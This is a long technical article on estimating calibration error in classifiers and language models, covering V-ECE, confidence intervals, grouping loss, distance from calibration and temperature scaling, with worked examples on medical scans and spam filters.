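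Kernel methods replace the bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at confidence 0.8, they use all the test cases but give most weight to those with confidences near 0.8. This prevents cases from jumping between bins, but someone must choose the width of the average, called the bandwidth. The method also relies on accuracy changing little within that width, and a bandwidth that suits one kind of data may not suit another. Roelofs and colleagues tested a kernel estimator from 2020 that had performed well on its inventors' artificial example. On realistic confidences, it had much more bias than any of the binned estimators.

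Kernel-smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2024, chooses its bandwidth automatically. According to *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), it is a consistent estimator of the distance from calibration, not of the true calibration error. This distance measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the nearest calibrated model, and it can be much smaller than the true error. In the example with a true error of 0.49, all the confidences are within 0.01 of 0.5 and about half the answers are right. Changing every confidence to 0.5 would make the model calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01. The distance is arguably more useful to a person reading the confidences, because nobody would act differently on 0.495 and 0.505.

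Berta and colleagues propose a new estimator, V-ECE, that replaces the bins with a fitted classifier. They split the test set into five parts and, for each part, fit a classifier on the other four, so that it is never evaluated on the cases used to fit it. The classifier predicts from the original model's output how likely that model is to be right. They use this prediction only to decide whether each confidence in the remaining part is too low or too high. If the confidence is too low, the case's score is its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. If it is too high, the score is the confidence minus the outcome. The average score is the estimated calibration error.

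For the scans at 0.82, the correct verdict is "too low", which gives an average score of 0.92 − 0.82 = 0.10. For those at 0.98, it is "too high", which gives 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10. The estimate is therefore 0.10, the true value. The wrong verdict on either group would change that group's score to −0.10. In a perfectly calibrated group, both verdicts score zero on average. Mistakes by the fitted classifier can therefore lower the estimate but not raise it, so the expected value of V-ECE is never above the true calibration error. On a particular test set, the estimate can still be too high by chance.

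For two-label classifiers, the method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. It works on top answers too, if "right" and "wrong" are treated as the two labels. On the scans, it would attribute 0.05 of the error to each. Separating them helps in setting a threshold, because overconfidence causes the system to answer cases it should have handed over, while underconfidence causes unnecessary reviews.

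Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 classifiers with two labels and 168 with three to 26, all trained on tabular data. They fitted a model to each classifier's real results and used it to generate new labels, so that they knew the true calibration error. With two labels and absolute gaps, V-ECE was more accurate than 11 of the 16 other estimators, but plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins did about as well. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the generated test sets, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error.

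The gain was clearer with more than two labels, where the estimators had to measure full-vector calibration error. V-ECE was the most accurate of the five that could do this, but it typically recovered only 72% of the error with absolute gaps and 30% with squared ones. A kernel method, the only competitor that wasn't a variant of V-ECE, overestimated the error on 99% of the test sets. Many of the two-label classifiers were already well calibrated, and results on tabular data may not hold for images or text.

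For top-answer ECE, equal-mass bins may be accurate enough, and the main advantage of V-ECE is that the direction of its error is known. This helps someone show that a model is miscalibrated, but it doesn't help a developer show that a model is safe to rely on, because the true calibration error may be higher than the estimate. V-ECE also misses errors that the fitted classifier fails to learn, such as the rapid alternation in the 0.49 example.

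### How much a finite test set can show

A single estimate doesn't show how much of the value could be chance. The usual remedy is a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in, say, 90% of repeated samples. Many researchers use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the error each time. But even a perfectly calibrated model shows some gaps between confidence and accuracy in its test sample by chance. Resampling keeps these gaps and adds more noise, so the interval can end up too high.

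Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, confirm the problem in simulations with 100 cases, where the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained the true value much less than 90% of the time for models with a small error. They instead derive an interval for the RMS calibration error from a debiased estimate. On large samples, this estimate behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models, and the interval accounts for both cases. It includes zero whenever a calibrated model could plausibly have produced the estimate by chance.

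The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data, Sun and colleagues estimated an error of 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which would mean the model is miscalibrated. Their own interval ran from 0 to 8.27%, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration.

They also asked four small language models for stated confidences on 100 business ethics questions from MMLU. With 20 bins, the models' ordinary ECEs were 37.26%, 13.92%, 9.02% and 7.20%. Only the first, for Llama-2-7b-chat, differed significantly from perfect calibration. If the confidences were spread evenly, each bin would hold five answers, and at confidence 0.8 noise alone would produce an ECE of about 14%.

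These results don't show that the other three models are calibrated, because 100 questions are enough to detect only very large errors. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues found that with fewer than 500 cases, you can reliably detect only errors above 10%, and that detecting an error of 2% takes more than 10,000 cases. Many language model benchmarks are smaller than that.

The intervals also require the test cases to be independent of each other and of the training data. When Sun and colleagues mixed training images into the test set of an overfitted network, the estimated error fell, and with training images alone it was almost zero. The estimate could also fall for a language model that saw the benchmark during training. The theory also requires accuracy to change smoothly with confidence, and every bin's share of the cases to shrink towards zero as the number of bins grows. GPT-5.2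 gave 42% of its answers the same confidence, so one bin always holds at least that share, and for stated confidences the intervals are only a rough guide.

### What to state alongside an ECE

Readers can't interpret an ECE without knowing how many test cases it was computed from, how many bins were used, and whether the bins had equal width or equal mass. They also need to know whether it covers only the top answer, whether the gaps are absolute or squared, and whether the authors corrected for noise. For stated confidences, the report should also give the prompt, the scale, and the rule for values that fall on a bin edge. Dai and Wang recommend looking at the distribution of confidences before interpreting any calibration measure, and a small histogram is enough to show whether most answers share two or three values.

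Reporting ECE for several numbers of bins, such as 10, 20 and 40, shows how much the choice of bins matters. If ECE rises with the number of bins, the cause may be noise or calibration error that the wider bins hid. A simulation can help to tell which. It keeps the model's confidences, marks each answer right at random with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE with the same bins. The average over 1,000 repetitions estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would get. If the measured ECE rises much more than this average as bins are added, the wider bins were probably hiding error.

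Suppose a paper reports a top-answer ECE of 0.031 on 2,000 test cases, with 15 equal-mass bins and most confidences near 0.8. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.028 on the same test, so the result is no evidence of miscalibration. With 200,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model would average only about 0.003, so nearly all of an ECE of 0.031 would reflect real miscalibration.

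## What a low calibration error does not show

A model's confidence could be useless for deciding which cases to hand over even if its true calibration error is exactly zero and the test set is so large that neither noise nor the choice of bins matters.

### The constant forecaster

Two programs that read the same 200 scans and each get 150 right can both be perfectly calibrated even if they report different confidences. Suppose the first reports a confidence of 0.75 on every scan. The second reports 0.95 on 100 scans, of which it gets 95 right, and 0.55 on the other 100, of which it gets 55 right.

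If an error costs as much as four reviews, the threshold is 0.75. The first program then answers all 200 scans and makes 50 errors, at a cost of 200 reviews. A higher threshold would send all 200 scans to a radiologist, at the same cost. No threshold does better, because the program gives every scan the same confidence and a threshold cannot separate them. The second program answers 100 scans with five errors and sends the other 100 to a radiologist, for a total cost of 120 reviews.

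The Brier score does tell the two programs apart. Count only whether the top answer is right, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the confidence and c the accuracy among all cases with that confidence. Then p − y is the sum of p − c and c − y, and squaring and averaging gives:

average of (p − y)² = average of (p − c)² + average of (c − y)²

The cross term, 2(p − c)(c − y), drops out because p − c is fixed at any one confidence, while the outcomes y average to c. The first term on the right is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement loss, which equals the average of c(1 − c). If a is the overall accuracy, the refinement loss can also be written as:

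a(1 − a) − variance of c

The variance of c measures how well the confidences separate more reliable cases from less reliable ones. Both programs have a(1 − a) = 0.1875 and no calibration error, so their Brier scores differ only because of this variance. It is zero for the constant forecaster, which has a Brier score of 0.1875, and 0.04 for the other program, which has a Brier score of 0.1475.

### How to win on ECE without improving the model

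Anyone can turn a real classifier into a constant forecaster. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) do this with a method they call mean replacement recalibration. They measure the classifier's accuracy on a holdout set, then report that number as the confidence in every answer. The answers stay the same, so accuracy does too.

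They tried it on a pretrained image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet images as the holdout set and 40,000 for testing:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.5% | 0.241 | infinite |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.2% | 0.275 | 1.45 |

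Mean replacement has by far the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Its calibration error was also 0.2% with equal-mass bins and with kernel smoothing, so a more elaborate calibration measure would not have revealed the problem. Any measure that gives zero to every calibrated model also gives zero to a model that always predicts the overall frequency of the outcome.

The log-loss makes the damage look somewhat worse than it is. Mean replacement produces only one probability, so Chidambaram and Ge divide the remaining 0.149 equally among the other 999 labels. Whenever the answer is wrong, the true label has a probability of about 0.00015, which gives a loss of 8.8. Wrong answers account for about 1.31 of the 1.45 log-loss.

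Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides accuracy and ECE, and point out that Guo and colleagues put their log-loss results in an appendix. They don't dispute these papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they want every new paper to report a proper score next to the calibration error so that readers can see whether a method improved calibration by discarding information. In the table, temperature scaling improves all three scores, so it passes this test.

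The proper score can't replace the calibration error, though, because it stays well above zero even for an honest forecaster of uncertain events.

The same problem arises with language models. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) study process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning. They warn that binned measures can give a good score to a predictor that always predicts the dataset's average success rate, because all its predictions fall in one bin. They want to use more computation on problems where success looks less likely, and such a predictor would not help with that.

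### Averages hide groups

Perfect calibration can also hide differences between groups, as it did with the old and new scanning machines. Suppose a program reports 0.8 on 100 scans and gets all 50 of the adults' scans right but only 30 of the 50 children's. Its overall accuracy matches the 0.8 it reports, but its accuracy on the children's scans is only 0.6.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure this kind of error with the grouping loss. Let q be the true probability that the answer is right for one particular input. The refinement loss then splits in the same way as the Brier score did:

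average of (c − y)² = average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence. The second is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a model whose confidence equals q in every case. If all the scans within each age group are alike, the refinement loss of 0.16 consists of 0.04 grouping loss and 0.12 irreducible loss.

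The split also shows that a constant forecaster isn't always a bad model. If every answer truly has a 75% chance of being right given its scan, the forecaster's grouping loss is zero and no better forecast exists. If the right and wrong answers are fully predictable from the scans, all 0.1875 of its Brier score is grouping loss. ECE and the Brier score are the same in both cases.

Recalibration doesn't help, because any function of the confidence alone still gives the adults and the children the same number. A correction would also need to use information from the input.

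The true probabilities are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They bin the cases by confidence, then use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions based on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. They fit the tree on half of the data and measure the accuracy in each region on the other half. If accuracy varies between a bin's regions by more than chance and the bin's width would explain, the model has grouping loss. The method can't detect differences in true probability within a region, so a model with a low estimate may still have a high grouping loss.

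They tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. One network, ConvNeXt, looked calibrated after isotonic regression but was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. A language model that classified questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it hadn't seen in training, but they found no evidence of it on topics it had seen. Hidden groups may therefore matter most when the cases differ from the training data, which is also when it is most important to identify the cases a system should hand over.

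The harm from a hidden group depends on the threshold. At 0.75, the program answers all 100 scans and makes 20 errors, which are as bad as 80 reviews. Answering only the adults' scans and handing over the children's would reduce the total to the equivalent of 50 reviews. At a threshold of 0.5, the program should answer both groups, so the grouping loss would do no harm.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, analyze the general case of decisions between two actions. They split the avoidable cost into a part that recalibration can remove and a part due to the grouping loss. They derive upper and lower limits on the second part from only the accuracy at each confidence level, the grouping loss and the costs. For the 100 scans, the lower limit is 12 reviews and the true figure is 30. In their experiments on language tasks, these limits identified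 the cases in which fine-tuning the model improved decisions more than recalibration alone.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, such as children, scans from the old machine, and children scanned on the old machine. The algorithm searches for a group in which the predictions are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. A constant forecaster fails this standard if any group's accuracy differs from the average.

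In Perez-Lebel and colleagues' experiments, multicalibration reduced losses from decisions more than ordinary recalibration did, and took less effort than fine-tuning. But it needs far more data, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider it impractical in common settings such as classification with a moderately large number of labels. It also applies only to the groups in the collection, so someone has to think to include the old machine, or at least record which machine took each scan.

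### A tiny change can create a large error

The true calibration error can also be high for a model that is almost calibrated. Suppose the constant forecaster starts to report 0.749 instead of 0.75 on the scans it gets right, and 0.751 on those it gets wrong. Nobody reading the reports would notice a shift of 0.001. But the accuracy is now 1 at a confidence of 0.749 and 0 at a confidence of 0.751, so the true calibration error rises from zero to 0.75 × 0.251 + 0.25 × 0.751, or about 0.376.

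The opposite shift, to a confidence of 0.751 on right answers and 0.749 on wrong ones, raises the error by almost the same amount, to 0.374. With a threshold of 0.75, this program would answer every scan it gets right and hand over every scan it gets wrong. The calibration error is therefore almost the same for the best possible sorting of cases as for the worst.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, regard this discontinuity as a basic flaw. They argue that it matters for real networks because a network may give nearly every input a different confidence, and its true calibration error could then greatly overstate how far it is from being calibrated.

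Their remedy is the distance from calibration, the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest calibrated model. They define it for predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the top answer is right. For the shifted program, moving every confidence back to 0.75 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.001. The distance cannot exceed the true calibration error, because replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that confidence calibrates the model, and the average change this makes equals the true calibration error. The distance also cannot jump, because changing the predictions by ε on average changes it by at most ε, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains.

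A list of confidences marked right or wrong isn't enough to determine the distance, because the distance also depends on the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues construct two situations with exactly the same predictions and outcomes but different distances. In the first, the distance is at most 0.02, because swapping predictions between some inputs makes the model calibrated with only small changes to the predictions. In the second, no such swap exists, and the distance is at least 0.1.

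Calibration distance is hard to measure even with access to the inputs. Qiao (2026) proves in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the data. Estimating it from samples requires a number of cases that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is too many to collect for images or text.

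Błasiok and colleagues therefore recommend substitutes that need only predictions and outcomes. The smooth calibration error multiplies each case's error (the outcome minus the prediction) by a weight between −1 and 1 and takes the average. It uses the weights that make this average largest, provided that they change no faster than the prediction does. This condition gives 0.749 and 0.751 nearly the same weight, so their errors cancel. Without it, the result would be the true calibration error. The smooth calibration error is between half and twice the lower distance, which is the smallest distance compatible with the observed predictions and outcomes.

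People who want to keep their bins can add the bin width to the binned error to get an upper limit on the distance from calibration, apart from sampling noise. This limit is cautious, because with ten bins of width 0.1, a binned error of 0.02 shows only that the distance is at most 0.12.

### What the true calibration error guarantees

A small distance from calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions when a threshold is used. The program that reports 0.749 when right and 0.751 when wrong is within 0.001 of being calibrated. But with a threshold of 0.75, out of 100 scans it answers only the 25 it gets wrong and sends the 75 it gets right for needless review. Counting each error as four reviews, the total is equivalent to 175 reviews. Someone who knew what the two confidences meant would accept the 75 right answers and send only the other 25 scans for review.

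Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, use an example of this kind to defend the true calibration error. They show that this error limits how much anyone can lose by treating the forecasts as accurate. Suppose a system chooses between acting and escalating by comparing its confidence p with a threshold t. It chooses wrongly only if t lies between p and the actual accuracy c. The extra loss per case is then |c − t| times the loss from an error, and |c − t| can't exceed |c − p|. Averaged over all cases, the extra loss is therefore at most the true calibration error times the loss from an error.

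For the shifted program, this limit is 0.376 × 4, or about 1.5 reviews per scan. The actual extra loss is also 1.5 reviews per scan (175 minus 25, divided by 100), so no tighter guarantee holds in general.

The limit is usually loose. The program with an ECE of 0.08 gave confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, where its accuracy was 0.84, 0.70 and 0.60. If these figures held for the whole population, the limit would be 0.32 reviews per scan. At the threshold of 0.75, only the middle group is handled wrongly, which causes a loss of 0.06 reviews per scan. The group at 0.95 has the largest gap but adds no loss, because its accuracy of 0.84 is also above the threshold.

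The guarantee holds for every threshold at once, which helps a developer who doesn't know how much errors will harm users. It also extends beyond two actions. Rossellini and colleagues cite work by Hu and Wu (2024) on the largest loss that miscalibration can cause in any decision whose payoffs stay within a fixed range. As a fraction of that range, this loss is at least the square of the true calibration error and at most roughly the error itself. For an error of 0.04, the largest loss is therefore between 0.16% and about 4% of the range.

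But the comparison is only with the best possible use of the same confidences. The constant forecaster has no loss by this standard, even though the second program saves the equivalent of 80 reviews on the same 200 scans. The comparison also leaves out the loss from the hidden group of children.

### Can a measure be both testable and useful?

The guarantee also concerns the true calibration error, which test data alone can't determine. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show this for the squared error in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. If a model's predictions fill some interval around 0.5, any estimator's average is off by at least 0.125 on some data, however many test cases there are.

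Rossellini and colleagues describe the dilemma with two requirements. A measure is testable if we can tell from a finite sample whether it is small, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. The true calibration error is actionable but not testable. They class the distance from calibration as testable but not actionable, although given Qiao's result, only the lower distance is testable.

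Their compromise is the cutoff calibration error. It is the largest gap, over all possible ranges of confidence, between the number of right answers that the confidences in the range imply and the actual number, divided by the number of all the cases, inside the range or not. For the 100 scans with an ECE of 0.08, the range with the largest gap contains the confidences 0.75 and 0.95. They imply 70 right answers and the program got 63, so the cutoff calibration error is 7/100, or 0.07.

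Cutoff calibration error detects the problem in the shifted program, where it is about 0.19. It misses the rapidly alternating model that Kumar and colleagues constructed, because the errors average out over any range wide enough to hold many cases. Rossellini and colleagues accept this because a user could exploit such a pattern only with a rule that switched back and forth as confidence rose, like carrying an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20 and 50%. Their guarantee covers only rules that switch at most once. Compared with the best of these rules, taking the forecasts at face value adds a loss of at most twice the cutoff calibration error, when the losses from the two kinds of mistake are scaled to sum to one.

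In a simulation, researchers fitted logistic regression to 500 cases 100 times, varying how badly the model suited the data. Low values of both the true calibration error and the cutoff calibration error were associated with small losses at a threshold of 0.35. The distance from calibration was only weakly related to the losses, and sometimes hardly at all.

The cutoff calibration error measured on n cases is proven only to be within about 22/√n of its population value, with 95% probability. That margin is 0.22 for 10,000 cases, and reducing it to 0.02 would take more than a million. The actual estimation error is probably much smaller, since worst-case proofs of this kind tend to have constants larger than necessary, but a developer who needs a formal guarantee can't rely on that.

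Chatterjee and Barber propose another testable measure, rankECE. They sort the cases by prediction, multiply each case's error by its neighbour's, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, neighbours' errors are unrelated and the products average to zero. The average is positive when the model is miscalibrated, because neighbours then tend to err in the same direction. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the squared calibration error, and is close to it unless the gap between accuracy and prediction fluctuates wildly. The method needs no bins or bandwidth. For 10,000 cases, its proven margin of error is about 0.03 with 95% probability. Because rankECE is on the squared scale, this corresponds to an RMS calibration error of about 0.17.

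## How temperature scaling works and what it leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidences rather than measuring them. Researchers usually judge the result by ECE, so the noise and binning errors in ECE also affect most claims about how well the method works.

### Fitting one number

The method starts from a finished network. The developer freezes its weights, runs it on the holdout set and records the logits for each case. The next step is to divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

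probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the program that reads scans produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for healthy, benign and malignant. The table shows what different temperatures do to its probabilities:

| T | Healthy | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

At T = 1 nothing changes. A T above 1 lowers the confidence, which with three classes approaches 1/3 as T grows. A T below 1 raises the confidence towards 1. An overconfident model therefore needs a T above 1.

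The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the holdout set. For example, a spam filter might report a confidence of 0.95 on every email but classify only 80% of the holdout emails correctly. Its two logits differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The loss is lowest when the filter reports 0.80, which requires a difference of ln 4, or 1.39. The best T is therefore 2.94/1.39, or about 2.12, and it cuts the average loss from 0.64 to 0.50.

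When confidences vary from case to case, there is no such shortcut, so a computer has to search for T. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Guo and colleagues' search took about ten iterations and a fraction of a second.

At the best T, the model's average loss on the holdout set equals the average loss it would have if its scaled probabilities were true. An overconfident model has a higher loss than it would if its probabilities were true, and raising T removes the difference. In 2023, Clarté and colleagues proposed a more direct rule, choosing the T that makes average confidence equal to accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro describe this rule as competitive with the usual one.

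Training a network to minimise the log-likelihood loss makes it miscalibrated, yet temperature scaling fixes this by minimising the same loss. The usual explanation is that a large network can overfit its training data, while a single number fitted on fresh data hardly can. Mattei and Loureiro consider this explanation incomplete, because some theoretical results show that calibration doesn't simply get worse as models gain parameters.

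The fit goes wrong if the model makes no errors on the holdout set. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so minimizing it pushes the model toward complete certainty in every prediction. This could easily happen with a small sample, since a classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of classifying all 50 cases in a holdout set correctly. One remedy is to require T to be at least 1, but this leaves underconfident models uncorrected.

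The method also works when a provider returns only probabilities and no logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, this means taking square roots. The scan's 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 become 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205, and dividing 0.919 by the total gives 0.63 for "healthy", as before.

Language models also have a setting called temperature, but users normally adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied, not to correct the model's confidence. For a classifier, a higher T always spreads the probabilities more evenly across the labels. But for text, Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-word example in which raising the temperature at each word makes the text as a whole more predictable.

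### The 2017 results

Cox used the same rescaling in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated, but it was Guo and colleagues who made it the standard correction for neural networks. These are some of their ECEs, in percent, with 15 equal-width bins:

| Task | No correction | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-110) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
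| ImageNet (ResNet-152) | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.36 |
| 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and the last two tasks are to sort news articles by topic. Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and added constant. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant.

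Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so with unlimited data it could never have a higher log-loss. But for 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters to fit, and the CIFAR-100 holdout set had only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling fitted the noise in those images and left the network worse calibrated than before. Vector scaling avoided this problem but gained little from its extra parameters, because the multipliers it learned were nearly all the same. Guo and colleagues concluded that the networks' miscalibration was simple enough to correct with one parameter.

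Temperature scaling worked less well on the news tasks. On 20 News, it removed only about half of the ECE, and histogram binning did slightly better. On Reuters, where the model was already well calibrated, the ECE rose by 0.06 percentage points, which corresponds to about one of the 2,189 test articles. Even where temperature scaling did well, ECE may understate the remaining error, since the bins used to compute it can hide part of that error.

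Later experiments give similar figures for networks trained in the same way. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 17.11% to 2.31%. There was less error to correct when the same network was trained with a method designed to limit overconfidence. Its ECE fell from 4.71% to 2.41% with one such method and stayed at 1.48% with another.

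*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. Temperature scaling also corrects underconfidence, using a T below 1. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, but an older vision transformer's only from 0.038 to 0.021. Two more flexible methods, isotonic regression and a smooth curve called a spline, did even better on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on four sets of medical images. Small samples may be part of the reason, since one of those sets has only 780 images in total.

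### How it compares now

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 1,791 model-dataset pairs. It ranks methods by how much each lowers the Brier score. This is a fair way to compare corrections to the same model, because no function of a model's probabilities can lower its refinement loss, so any fall in the score must come from better calibration.

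The table shows the average reduction in Brier score, multiplied by 100, on tasks with more than two labels. The ranking includes the uncorrected model.

| Task | Temperature scaling | Rank | Best method | Plain matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, six datasets | 4.09 | 8th of 20 | 5.17 (structured matrix scaling) | −10.12 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 3rd of 10 | 0.42 (ensemble temperature scaling) | too slow to run |
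| Tabular data, classical models | 0.41 | 11th of 20 | 0.65 (CatBoost) | −0.04 |
| Tabular data, recent models | −0.02 | 10th of 20 | 0.03 (spline) | −0.06 |

Temperature scaling now ranks in the middle among methods by this measure, but it is fairly safe. On the six image datasets, it achieved about 79% of the best method's gain. On the recent tabular models, it made the score very slightly worse, but those models had almost nothing to correct, and the loss is within the margin of error.

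Structured matrix scaling, which performed best overall, has as many parameters as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017, but it penalises large departures from a simple correction. The penalties depend on the number of labels and holdout cases. The main problem with the older version was therefore overfitting, and a correction with many parameters can work well if it is regularised.

A system that uses only the confidence in the top answer has less reason to switch from temperature scaling to structured matrix scaling. On the image datasets, temperature scaling reduced top-answer ECE by 8.58 percentage points and structured matrix scaling reduced it by 8.87. The newer method gained most on the Brier score, which covers the probabilities of all the labels. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings could change for top-answer calibration, and they tested no language models.

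Nobody has fully explained why temperature scaling works so well with a single parameter. Mattei and Loureiro call the question "wide open", because even in very simple cases the ideal correction is usually not a plain rescaling of the logits.

### The answer stays the same, and sometimes the order does too

Dividing all the logits for a case by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The top answer and the ranking of the other labels therefore stay the same, and so does accuracy.

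Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the model's answer. A linear correction, such as matrix scaling, computes each new logit as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. Vector scaling is also linear, and it can change the answer. If it doubles only the logit for "malignant", a scan with logits of 2 for benign and 1.5 for malignant switches from benign to malignant. A more flexible correction that never changes the answer must be nonlinear.

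Temperature scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it can neither introduce mistakes nor correct them. Matrix scaling can change the predicted class. In *CalArena*, plain matrix scaling lowered accuracy on the image datasets by 4.4 percentage points, while structured matrix scaling raised it by 0.8. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, which have the least to gain from changed predictions.

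With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the order of the cases by confidence unchanged. The confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by T preserves their order. At T = 2, for example, a confidence of 0.9 always becomes 0.75. A spam filter that abstains below 0.9 before scaling will therefore abstain on the same emails afterwards if its threshold is lowered to 0.75.

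Whether scaling helps such a filter therefore depends on how the developer sets its threshold. If the developer tunes the threshold on labelled data, for instance to keep the selective error under 2%, scaling changes the threshold's value but the filter still acts on the same emails. If the developer sets the threshold by how bad an error is compared with a review, scaling does change the decisions. When an error is as bad as four reviews, the threshold is 0.75 whatever the model's confidences are. Before scaling, the filter would act on every email with a raw confidence of at least 0.75. After scaling with T = 2, it would act only on those with a raw confidence of at least 0.9, which is the right policy if the scaled confidences are accurate.

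With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose a program with eleven labels reads two scans. On the first, the top logit is 2, one other logit is 0, and the remaining nine labels have probabilities near zero. On the second, the top logit is 5 and the other ten logits are 0.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First scan (one serious rival) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
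| Second scan (ten weak rivals) | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Before scaling, the program is more confident about the second scan, and afterwards about the first. A higher temperature gives unlikely answers a larger share of the probability, and ten of them together take a lot from the most likely one. If the program can answer only one of the two scans, scaling changes which one it answers.

Temperature scaling could make abstention better or worse, because the fit minimizes log-loss on the holdout set and doesn't optimize the ranking of predictions by confidence. A developer with many labels should therefore compare selective error at the same answer rate before and after scaling.

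### Better calibrated, but no more answers

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows that recalibration can do little when a model's confidence scores rank its answers poorly. In the main test, seven language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Confidence was the probability a model assigned to its chosen option.

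Grimbly measured how well confidence orders the answers using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random order would score 0.5 and a perfect order 1. The models averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

On average, a model could answer 7.6% of the questions in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate on all the English questions. If its confidences had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the average would have been 50.8%. Low accuracy therefore explains about half of the shortfall from 100%, and the poor ranking explains most of the rest.

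Grimbly then recalibrated each model's confidence separately for each language with Platt scaling, fitted on half of the questions and tested on the other half. ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the share of questions answered at the English error rate was still 7.5%, because Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that always rises, so it can't reorder the cases. The result was similar for confidences that the models stated in words. Their ECE fell to 0.04, while their AUROC remained close to chance.

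Temperature scaling of the four options' logits might have changed the order of the questions slightly, so the result doesn't apply to it exactly. With one fixed threshold for all languages, a service would probably have let through many wrong answers in African languages before recalibration and far fewer afterwards. But recalibration couldn't identify more questions that were safe to answer.

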